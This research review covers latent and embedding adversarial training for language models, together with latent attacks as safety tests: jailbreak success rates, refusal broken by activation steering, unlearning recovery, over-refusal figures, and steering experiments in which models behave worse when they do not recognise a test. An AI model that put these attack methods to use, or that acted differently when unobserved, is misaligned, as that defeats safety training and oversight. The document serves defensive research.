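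Xhonneux and colleagues also compared how well models resisted embedding attacks during training with how well they resisted GCG afterwards. The losses under the two attacks had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). The paper doesn't give the number of models compared, but the p-value implies there were four. With four data points, the p-value of a correlation $r$ is $1 - |r|$, so 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. Three or five points would give a very different p-value. The correlation therefore rests on four versions of one model, Gemma, and one kind of text attack.

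A model that resists GCG, which appends gibberish to a request, may still be vulnerable to PAIR, which rewrites the request fluently. CAT reduced GCG's success rate on Phi-3-mini from 25% to 5% but left PAIR's at 40%. On Mistral-7B, it reduced GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. CAPO, however, reduced PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini to zero.

A major advantage of embedding attacks is their speed. R2D2, an earlier method, runs GCG during training to produce real text attacks. One training step on Mistral-7B took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT or CAPO, though R2D2 used batches four times as large.

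### Adding attacks on deeper layers

Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model against combined attacks on its embeddings and four deeper layers, and compared it with a model given refusal training alone. The table gives their averages over three training runs of Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training alone | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
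| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Success of plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Success of PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success of GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Here, unlike in the CAT experiments, refusal training alone provided most of the protection. The exception was PAIR, which succeeded more often after refusal training and less often after training with perturbations. The two studies used different refusal data and loss functions, which may explain why refusal training helped so much more here.

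The table doesn't separate the effect of training against deeper attacks from that of training against embedding attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 2 against embedding attacks alone, which reduced GCG's success rate from 16.8% to 1.9% and left little room for the deeper attacks to improve on. The automatic grader mislabelled some failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower.

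Some prompts written by hand still got around the training. One asked about the history of Molotov cocktails for school and then how to make one.

### The theory of Fu and Wang

Fu and Wang use a simplified transformer to explain one way that embedding perturbations could protect against input attacks. Each prompt contains $N$ example inputs $x_i$ with their outputs $y_i$, followed by a query $x_q$. The hidden linear rule connecting inputs to outputs differs between prompts, so the model must infer it from the examples. An embedding matrix $W$ turns each input into a vector.

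The attacker moves these vectors, within ε, to increase the squared error of the model's prediction for the query. Fu and Wang could not solve this contest exactly, so they replaced the training loss with a simpler upper bound and solved for the model that minimises it. Its prediction is

$$\hat y = \tfrac1N\, Y X^\top W^\top\big(W\,\Gamma\Lambda\, W^\top + \text{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\varepsilon^2 I\big)^{-1} W\Lambda\, x_q$$

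where $X$ and $Y$ contain the example inputs and outputs, Λ is the covariance of the inputs, $\text{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is their total variance, and Γ is close to Λ when there are many examples.

The effect of ε is easiest to see with one-dimensional inputs. If the inputs have a variance of 1, there are many examples, and the embedding multiplies each input by $a$, the formula reduces to approximately

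$$\hat y \approx \frac{a^2}{a^2+\varepsilon^2}\,\hat s\,x_q$$

where $\hat s$ is the slope that the model estimates from the examples. Suppose that $a = 1$, the true slope is 2 and the query is 3, so the correct answer is 6. With ε = 0, the model answers 6. If an attacker alters the examples so that the estimated slope doubles, it answers 12. With ε = 3, the model answers 0.6 without an attack and 1.2 with one. The attack now moves the answer by only 0.6, but the answer was already wrong by 5.4.

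A larger ε therefore makes the model more robust by making it respond less to its examples. If $W$ stays fixed and ε keeps growing, the model eventually outputs 0 for every query, much as an over-trained chat model might refuse every request.

The main theorem gives an upper bound on the error when an attacker changes the last $M$ inputs by up to ρ each:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

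The σ's are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches inputs along different directions. As ε grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the constant at the end remains. The average error of a model that always answers 0 is also a constant, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a robust model is still useful. A falling upper bound also doesn't prove that the error falls.

The bound is loose when some singular values are very large or very small. Suppose that ε is close to zero and $W$ has two singular values. If both are 1, the ratio of $\sum_i\sigma_i^4$ to $\sigma_{\min}^4$ is 2. If they are 2 and 0.5, it is 257. Fu and Wang therefore propose ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to ordinary CAT for singular values that lie far from their average:

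$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

### Tests on six models

Fu and Wang trained six chat models with CAT and ER-CAT. They tested each on 100 harmful requests with six jailbreak methods, four that search for tokens to append and two that rewrite the prompt. To measure usefulness, they had another language model compare each model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the average success rate of the six attacks, calculated from Fu and Wang's results, and the share of comparisons each model won.

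| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
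| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT made every model more robust on average, including against attacks that rewrite the prompt. This is better evidence of transfer from embeddings to text than the correlation across four versions of Gemma. But every model also lost usefulness, and Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that an earlier Mistral-7B lost less than four points on MMLU. The models and training settings differ, but MMLU may also miss much of the damage, because a model that no longer writes good answers can still pick the right option.

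Compared with CAT, ER-CAT made Vicuna's and Mistral's answers more useful and Llama 2 more robust, but it did worse on both averages for Llama-3.1. Besides adding the penalty, Fu and Wang lowered the weight of the safety loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT, which could preserve usefulness by itself. When they varied the strength of the penalty, the results changed little, so the tests provide only weak support for the role of singular values.

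These tests also used only ε = 0.05, so they don't check the theory's main prediction, that a larger ε gives more robustness. The prediction may also not hold for full models, because a chat model has many nonlinear layers and takes words rather than numbers as input. The regression task also has no equivalent of a harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it. The theory can explain why perturbations make a model less sensitive to its input, but not how a model could resist a jailbreak and still distinguish killing a person from killing a Python process.

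### Newer variants

If training protects a model by changing something that many attacks rely on, training against more varied perturbations should protect it better. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea. Unlike the attacker in targeted LAT, its attacker does not aim for a chosen harmful answer and looks for 64 different vectors at once.

The attacker scales each of 64 vectors to a fixed length λ and adds it to the activations at layer 10, at every token position. For each vector, the attacker averages the resulting change in layer 20's activations over several harmful prompts. These 64 average changes form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the attacker maximises its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For columns of given lengths, this sum is largest when they are all perpendicular, so the objective rewards vectors with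 large effects in different directions. With some vectors, the perturbed model complied directly, while with others it answered in code, in another language or in character.

The table compares this method with targeted LAT and ReFAT, a 2025 method that moves the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. The jailbreak score is an average over seven attacks, calculated from the paper's results, and lower is better. Over-refusal is the share of prompts the model refuses on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

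| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: jailbreak score | Over-refusal | Llama-3-8B: jailbreak score | Over-refusal | Mistral-7B: jailbreak score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 10.0% | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 38.4% | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 16.7% | 7.2 | 29.9% | 12.1 | 3.6% |
| Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% | 5.3 | 4.2% |

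Targeted LAT and the target-free method differed most on CodeChameleon, an attack that hides the request in code. On Qwen, targeted LAT reduced the attack's score only from 23.3 to 19.9, while the target-free method reduced it to 6.3. The variety of perturbations seems to matter more than their number. In a separate test on Qwen, 64 very different vectors protected the model as well as a full set of 512, and much better than one targeted vector. Fine-tuning on the same refusals without any perturbation gave the least protection.

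In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) kept the embedding attacks and changed how much each training example counts. Their method, WARDEN, weights an example with loss $L$ in proportion to $e^{L/c}$. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight when $c = 1$ and 55% when $c = 10$. WARDEN adjusts $c$ during training. One version cut the average success rate of attacks on a Mistral model trained with CAPO from 44% to 21%.

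The same paper shows a gap between text attacks and embedding attacks. On Zephyr-7B, GCG succeeded on 15% to 22.5% of requests after CAT, but on none after MixAT, which trains on a mixture of embedding and text attacks. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT did not have this advantage over the published CAT model.

Other work aims to reduce the computation that this training requires. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) study attacks that append tokens to the input of language models that classify text. They freeze the model and train a small correction to its activations, with about 0.01% as many trainable parameters as the full model. Correcting only the last token failed, because attention carries the effects of perturbations at earlier tokens into the output. Correcting a window of final tokens at an early or middle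 layer worked better. They also computed the attacks on a smaller copy of the model, and the perturbations remained effective on the full one. Together, the two changes reduced computation per training step by 29.6%, at what they call a "moderate cost in robustness".

LAT also reduces usefulness much more in some models than in others, as Assogba and colleagues found when they compared it with their defence built on sparse autoencoders.

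### How lost meaning could cause over-refusal

When an attack gives a request to kill a person the activations of "How do I kill a Python process?", training the model to refuse also teaches it to refuse the Python question. Ordinary training data can correct this, but only if it contains similar questions. Imagine that one state appears in training with total weight $a$ when the label is a refusal and weight $b$ when it is a helpful answer. If the model refuses there with probability $q$, its loss is

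$$-a\log q - b\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = a/(a+b)$. If the two weights are equal, the model should refuse half the time. If the ordinary data contains no such question, $b$ is zero and the model should always refuse. General conversations rarely include questions about killing processes, so a developer could use plenty of ordinary data and still leave this region unprotected.

The type of attack should matter too. An untargeted attack only has to make the refusal less likely, which it can do by making the request look harmless. A targeted attack has to make a particular harmful answer likely. Instructions for killing a person are an unlikely reply to the Python question, so a successful targeted attack will probably keep some of the original request. It could also write the answer directly into the activations, in which case its success would be little evidence of how the model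 understood the prompt.

### Evidence for lost meaning

If lost meaning causes over-refusal, larger perturbations should cause more of it. Chen and colleagues come closest to testing this. They varied the perturbation length λ on Qwen2.5-7B and found the best robustness at a λ of about 15. Beyond that, over-refusal clearly increased, usefulness fell and robustness became slightly worse.

Perturbations up to λ = 15 also made the model's answers more harmful and more varied. Larger perturbations made the answers still more varied but less harmful. This could be because some perturbed prompts no longer expressed the harmful request, or because the model began to write nonsense. Chen and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, that large perturbations push the model into states unlike those it normally computes. The experiment covers one model, and they used a λ of only 1.5 for Llama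 and Mistral, so the threshold of 15 doesn't apply generally.

Even at the chosen strength, many perturbed prompts may carry the wrong label. In one run of the attack, between 62% and 72% of outputs counted as harmful after the first few steps. The rest may have included refusals, nonsense and harmless answers to some other request, but the paper doesn't report how many of each. The training used a refusal as the correct response in every case.

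Comparisons between kinds of attack suggest the opposite. ReFAT moves harmful prompts towards harmless ones by design, which is close to the error described above, so it should cause the most over-refusal. Chen and colleagues found that it caused less than targeted LAT on all three models. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that untargeted LAT harmed general performance less than targeted LAT did. Neither study matched the attacks for strength, so these comparisons are inconclusive. ReFAT's shift may also remove only the model's representation of a request as harmful, and leave the rest of the request's content unchanged.

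### Simpler explanations

Refusal training can cause over-refusal without any latent perturbation. In the Llama 2 experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, plain refusal training reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered from 97.6% to 93.6%. When latent attacks were added to the training, the model answered 96.2%. The margins of error overlap, so the latent attacks may not have helped, but there is no sign that they made over-refusal worse.

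R2D2 is an even clearer case, because it trains on real text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 version of Zephyr answered only 17 of their 40 harmless requests. It also refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions asked in chat format, while Zephyr with CAT refused 217 and the original Zephyr refused none. Perturbed activations cannot have caused R2D2's refusals, because its training doesn't use them.

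Xhonneux and colleagues blame the style of the training data. Nearly all the harmful examples were commands, such as "Give instructions". The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions. The researchers noticed the same sensitivity to style when chatting with their own models. This behavior fits a model that learned to refuse commands better than one that learned to refuse in too large a region around each harmful request, which would have no obvious reason to accept the polite version.

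Over-refusal can also rise or fall while the perturbation budget stays the same. Zhang and colleagues used the same 40 harmless requests to compare WARDEN with the methods it modifies. On Zephyr with CAPO, WARDEN reduced the number of requests answered from 39 to 22 or 19, depending on the version. On Llama-3-8B with CAT, one version reduced it from 40 to 26, while another left it at 40. On Llama 2 with CAPO, WARDEN raised it from 34 to 39.

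But this result doesn't rule out the possibility that some perturbed requests lost their harmful meaning. WARDEN gives the most weight to the perturbed examples that the model is least likely to refuse, and those could include the ones that now look like harmless requests. The differences may also partly reflect variation between training runs. The published version of CAT for Llama-3-8B answered 34 of the 40 requests, while the version that Zhang and colleagues retrained answered all of them.

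### Training that discourages over-refusal

Most of these methods protect usefulness by training on ordinary prompts without perturbations. Chen and colleagues add the same vectors to harmless prompts as to harmful ones, and train the model to respond to the harmless prompts as the original model would have without them. Adding one vector δ to two activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ leaves the difference between them unchanged:

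$$(h_1+\delta)-(h_2+\delta)=h_1-h_2$$

The information that distinguishes the two requests is therefore still present at that layer, and the model can learn to use it. A targeted attack can erase this information by choosing a separate δ for each harmful prompt.

Target-free LAT caused less over-refusal than targeted LAT on all three models, but it still at least roughly doubled each model's original rate. The improvement may not come from the perturbed harmless prompts, because Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 borderline harmless prompts from OR-Bench and did not test the two safeguards individually. Their over-refusal test also came from OR-Bench, though they kept the training and test sets separate.

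To test directly whether lost meaning contributes to over-refusal, a study could train two models with the same data and ε, varying only which perturbed examples they learn from. For the first model, a checker would look at the perturbed model's answer to each prompt before the training step and discard the example if the answer addressed a different request. The second model would train on an equally large random sample of perturbed examples. If the first model refused fewer harmless requests and resisted jailbreaks equally well, lost meaning would explain part of the over-refusal. None of these studies made that comparison.

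## What does a successful latent attack show when it is used as a test?

A successful latent attack shows that someone who can edit a model's activations can get the output the attack produced. Researchers often want to infer more, for example that a text attack probably exists, that the model still has a capability its developers tried to remove, or that its safety training has little margin. Each conclusion requires different evidence, and only some require a limit on the perturbation's size.

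| Conclusion | Limit on the perturbation | What must stay the same | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with the weights could do this | None | The output must answer the request | Other attacks open to the same person |
| A text attack probably exists | Close to states that prompts produce, unless data link the two kinds of attack | What the prompt asks for | Text attacks on the same models |
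| The capability is still present | Too little information to supply the answer | The question | A model that never had the capability |
| Safety training has little margin | Small beside ordinary variation in activations | The request and the model's other abilities | Harmless tasks under the same perturbation |

### Random changes to 12 open models

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added random vectors to the activations of 12 open models while the models answered harmful requests. They attacked each layer separately on 100 requests, for 43,200 attempts in total. Another language model judged whether each response was unsafe. The table gives results for four of the models, including two base models, which have had no safety training. In the last column, the attacker used gradients to choose the vector's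 direction.

| Model | Random vector, at least one layer | Random vector, best single layer | Chosen direction, best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 96% | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, safety-trained | 89% | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 99% | 69% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-trained | 96% | 41% | 82% |

Without an attack, the safety-trained models rarely gave unsafe responses. Gu and colleagues conclude that "minor latent shifts" can undo safety training because the training changes what models say without changing their internal representations enough. This conclusion is about how large a shift safety training can withstand, so it depends on how small the shifts were.

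### The size of a minor shift

Before adding a random vector δ to an activation $h$, Gu and colleagues rescale it so that its entries have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as those of $h$:

$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta-\mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h)$$

For any vector with $d$ entries, the average squared entry is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, and the squared length is $d$ times that. Since δ′ and $h$ share both μ and σ, they have the same length:

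$$\|\delta'\|^2 = d\,\big[\mu(h)^2+\sigma(h)^2\big] = \|h\|^2$$

The added vector therefore has the same length as the activation. The perturbation limits in continuous adversarial training are 0.05 to 0.3 times the average embedding length.

A random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to $h$ if the mean of the entries is close to zero. The sum of two vectors of equal length points halfway between them, so adding δ′ turns the activation by about 45° and makes it about 1.41 times as long.

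A 45° rotation at one token is not extreme, since a single typo can rotate an activation by a similar angle without changing the request. But a typo changes one token of the prompt, while this attack perturbs the activation again for every token the model writes. Attack success rates generally rose with the number of tokens generated.

A turn of 45° is also close to the angle of about 40° at which random perturbations began to change GPT-2 small's output. If larger models tolerate noise to a similar degree, a shift of this size could disrupt many behaviours, and refusal need not be especially fragile. One could test this by adding the same vectors while the model answers arithmetic questions. If arithmetic survives and refusals don't, safety training is less robust to these shifts than the model's other abilities. It would also help to find the smallest vector that defeats refusal, since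 the main experiments used only one relative size.

Without the rescaling, a random vector whose entries have a standard deviation of 1 would have a length of about 64 in Llama-3.1-8B, however short the activation was. Gu and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a model. For the safety-trained Llama, it averaged 702 with rescaling and 623,489 without. The model's ordinary responses averaged 886, which is strangely high compared with 4 for Qwen, so a few extreme responses may dominate the Llama averages.

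### One attempt per layer

The first column of results counts a request as broken if the attack worked on at least one layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each request gave the attacker 32 chances. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

With $p$ = 10%, this is already 97%. Real attempts are not independent, since Gu and colleagues found that the same requests tended to fail at several layers. Still, most single attempts did not turn a safe response into an unsafe one. Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 cases from eight of the models in which the perturbation did. Those models have 296 layers in total, which makes 29,600 attempts, so about 16% succeeded.

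Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The judge agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test responses. We don't know how many of its errors were false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, and these errors were independent, 32 attempts would produce at least one false alarm for 81% of requests. The low success rates without an attack suggest that the judge rarely flagged ordinary refusals, though perturbed responses may be harder to judge.

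The rate for the best single layer avoids most of this inflation and separates the models better. Safety training lowered Llama's rate from 69% to 41% on this measure, but only from 99% to 96% when success at any layer counted. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results still overstates the attack's success, but a tester could avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of requests and measuring success on another. The best-layer rate for the safety-trained Llama also varied from 42% to 65% across three sets of random vectors.

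If the attacker has the weights, it is reasonable to count an attack as successful when it works at any layer, because the attacker can generate 32 responses and keep the useful one. The fair comparison would then be 32 responses sampled from the unmodified model. The attacker may also have better options, such as fine-tuning the model, so resistance to latent attacks would not make open weights safe.

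### When the output falls apart

An attacker needs a usable answer, but strong perturbations often make the text incoherent before they produce one. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and averaged the difference between its activations and those of the original. They added this average difference, multiplied by a strength setting, to the original model's activations at layers 0 to 15. The table shows the results on 313 harmful requests. A response counted in the last column only if a judge found it both harmful and coherent.

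| Steering strength | Coherent responses | Coherent and harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 (100%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| 2 | At least 27 | 27 (8.6%) |
| 2.5 | At least 117 | 117 (37.4%) |
| 3 | 63 (20%) | 40 (12.8%) |
| 5 | 4 (1%) | 0 |

At strength 5, the model stopped answering, and some of its output consisted of formatting markers. A tester who tried only that strength would find no harmful responses and might wrongly call the model robust. At strength 3, far fewer responses were harmful than at 2.5, but 40 of the 63 coherent responses were harmful.

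The way a test scores nonsense can also raise or lower the measured success rate. Gu and colleagues told their judge to count harmless nonsense as safe, which lowers the rate when a perturbation ruins the text. In their steering tests, Mishra and colleagues counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense that contains no such phrase raises the rate. Reporting refusals, harmful answers and nonsense separately would avoid both problems.

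A coherent response may still fail to address the request. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deceiving the user. For misaligned behaviours such as deception and power-seeking, steering Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.3 out of 100 and prompting it scored 69.4. But across all behaviours, steered responses averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

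Steering produced about as much misaligned behaviour as a prompt did, but often in answers that drifted from the question. The quality scores cover all the behaviours together, so we can't tell from them how much quality fell in the misaligned answers. Hallucination scores were over 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, and some of that difference could come from confused text that a judge reads as false claims.

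As a control, Cao and colleagues built a second vector in the same way from a model trained on secure code. At strength 3 and layers 22 to 25, it produced no harmful responses to 613 requests, and all but one response were coherent. The insecure-code vector produced coherent harmful responses to 23% of the requests in one benchmark and 35% in the other. This shows that not every vector from fine-tuning breaks refusal. But the strength setting multiplies vectors that may have different lengths, so the secure-code vector could have been a smaller perturbation. Matching their lengths would show whether the direction made the difference.

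### Was the capability there already?

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and also teach it to refuse. If a latent attack then makes the model answer correctly, the knowledge may have survived, or the attack may have supplied it.

A random vector contains no information about the request, so if a model under a random perturbation gives detailed and accurate instructions, they must have come from its training or from the prompt. A random attack is therefore better evidence of the instructions' source than an optimised one. But Gu and colleagues mostly tested whether refusal failed, which is a weaker result than showing that the model gave such instructions. When they assembled their successful attacks into a benchmark, they generated only 50 tokens per response, and the perturbed response they print as an example contains only the introduction to a guide.

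An optimised vector can contain the answer. Specifying one of four options takes only two bits of information, and one activation can hold thousands, so a vector fitted to a single question can push the model towards the correct letter. Che and colleagues avoided this by optimising each attack on one set of questions and testing it on others.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that even that precaution may not be enough. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They optimised a latent attack to make a model answer 32 questions correctly, perturbing five layers with no limit on the size of the perturbations. The attack was surprisingly effective on new multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the same kind of questions came without a list of options and the researchers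 scored each possible answer separately.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the original benchmark, where random guessing scores 25%. The researchers had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but the attack still raised scores. Without the second format, a tester might have concluded that the filtered knowledge was still there.

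Weight changes can give clearer evidence. Che and colleagues tested eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. For six, a single training step on 64 harmless biology papers raised scores on questions about hazardous biology by more than 25 percentage points. The models could hardly have learned the hazardous material from one step on those papers, so most of it was probably still in the weights. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on text about biological threats.

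### The factor-of-safety argument

Users may later find failures that developers missed, so a failed search for harmful prompts doesn't prove that a model has none. Casper argues that stronger tests could help developers estimate how many failures they missed. By analogy with the factor of safety in construction, a model that withstands changes to its activations or weights might also withstand text attacks that nobody has tried.

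The argument for latent testing requires only that the test be at least as severe as the worst text attack, so the proof that steered states are almost surely unreachable from text does not refute it. Passing such a test would be evidence that the model resists text attacks, but failing it would not establish whether a successful text attack exists.

Che and colleagues tested the idea on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had undergone unlearning. They used five text attacks and six attacks on activations or weights, and measured how much of the lost knowledge each restored. One unlearning method lowered the model's score on hazardous biology from 70% to 26%, close to guessing. The best text attack raised it only to 28%, but the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%. With text attacks alone, the unlearning would have seemed successful.

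Fine-tuning attacks gave the most cautious estimates. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning restored at least as much knowledge as the best text attack. The same was true for 60 of the 65 when compared with a separate text attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the other researchers. These results support overload testing in general, but they come from changing weights, so they don't show that an attack on activations is an equally cautious test.

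Latent attacks had some predictive value. Models that were more vulnerable to attacks on embeddings or on layer 5 also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Che and colleagues predicted the success of the worst text attack on each model from the results of four other attacks. Predictions from text attacks alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the true results. When the four could also include attacks on activations and weights, the correlation rose to 0.83, so the predictions explained 69% of the variation instead of 59%. Latent attacks also took less compute, needing about 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, while GCG needed 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes.

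This evidence has limits:

- All 65 models come from the same original model, and 64 of them are checkpoints from eight training methods, so they are far from independent.
- The correlation between latent attacks and the Institute's secret attack was weak.
- Success on one set of biology questions did not strongly predict results on another.
- On nine chat models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between internal attacks and the main text attacks, though internal attacks correlated well with a separate attack that uses several turns of conversation.

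The last result matters most for jailbreaks, and nine models are too few to settle it. A test that breaks nearly every model is also little help in judging which one is safer against text attacks. In the study by Gu and colleagues, a short run of GCG succeeded on 14% of requests for the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B and 37% for the safety-trained Qwen. Random latent changes succeeded on 96% and 89% when success at any layer counted, which reverses the order of the two models.

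Models also differ from buildings in that a stronger perturbation can reveal less harm. A floor that collapses under one weight will collapse under a larger one, but in the steering experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, harmful responses rose with strength and then disappeared as the text degenerated. A test at high strength alone would have missed them. A safety margin for a model should therefore start from the smallest perturbation that causes harm.

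A model can also pass the test because it no longer works well. TAR, one of the eight methods Che and colleagues tested, kept the score on hazardous biology to 36% after the strongest attack, the lowest of the eight. But the resulting model scored 0.12 out of 1 for answering ordinary questions, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

### Steering in system cards

Some developers change a model's activations to test whether it behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a 2025 model, includes such experiments. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers steered against features related to evaluations, and against directions from contrasting sentences about whether a scenario was real or fictional. The model then mentioned being tested less often and sometimes gave more misaligned responses.

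Anthropic repeated the test on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, reports that steering made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions from operators, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with steering, its rates of misaligned behaviour stayed below those of two earlier models without steering.

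These tests are meant to support a fifth conclusion, that the model would behave worse if it did not suspect a test. This requires a strict form of semantic preservation, in which the perturbation removes the suspicion but leaves the request, the situation and the model's general ability to refuse unchanged. If the perturbation also weakens refusal directly, the model will cooperate with more misuse whatever it believes about being tested. Gu and colleagues found that random vectors, which have no particular meaning, can have this effect in smaller models.

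A tester can check for this with vectors of the same length that are unrelated to evaluations. According to gentic.news, a replication of Anthropic's method found that vectors from neutral pairs of sentences also shifted behaviour, sometimes in opposite directions, and that the effect did not always grow with steering strength. A result at one strength, without neutral vectors for comparison, would therefore be weak evidence that awareness of the test caused the change. Comparing a steered new model with unsteered older ones doesn't establish the cause either, because the older models might also have behaved worse under steering.

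### What a latent test should report

A steering strength has no fixed meaning on its own, because it multiplies a vector of unknown length. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a more informative unit to steer models towards honesty. A strength of 1 moves an activation by the distance between the average honest response and the average dishonest one, measured along the steering direction. If those averages are 5 and 2, a strength of 1 adds 3. They kept only settings at which coherence was at least 90% of the normal model's. This unit lets readers compare the push with differences between real responses, but it doesn't show how large the push is relative to the whole activation.

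A paper should also describe its search for an attack. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests models against tampering, gives the number of optimisation steps, the learning rate and the number of added vectors for its embedding attack. It also states that these settings were not tuned, because each run required seven to eight times the computing resources of a fine-tuning attack. Readers can therefore see that a better-tuned attack might succeed more often.

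For a latent test to be interpretable, its report should include:

- the layers and token positions under attack, and whether the perturbation continues while the model writes its response;
- the length of the perturbation relative to the activations at those positions, the angle by which it turns them, and whether any limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt;
- how the tester chose the direction, and whether one vector served all requests or each request had its own;
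- the number of layers, strengths and random vectors tried per request, with success rates for a single attempt as well as for the best one;
- results at several strengths, including the smallest at which harmful answers appear;
- separate counts of refusals, harmful answers, incoherent text and answers to a different request, along with the judge's error rates;
- results for the unmodified model with the same number of attempts, and for random or neutral vectors of the same length;
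- performance on harmless tasks under the same perturbation.

Repeated runs would also help. Cao and colleagues report coherent harmful responses to 23.3% of requests in their main comparison and 33.5% in a separate comparison of layers, although both comparisons used the same model, benchmark, layers and strength. In the second comparison, moving the attack one layer earlier reduced the rate to 14.4%.
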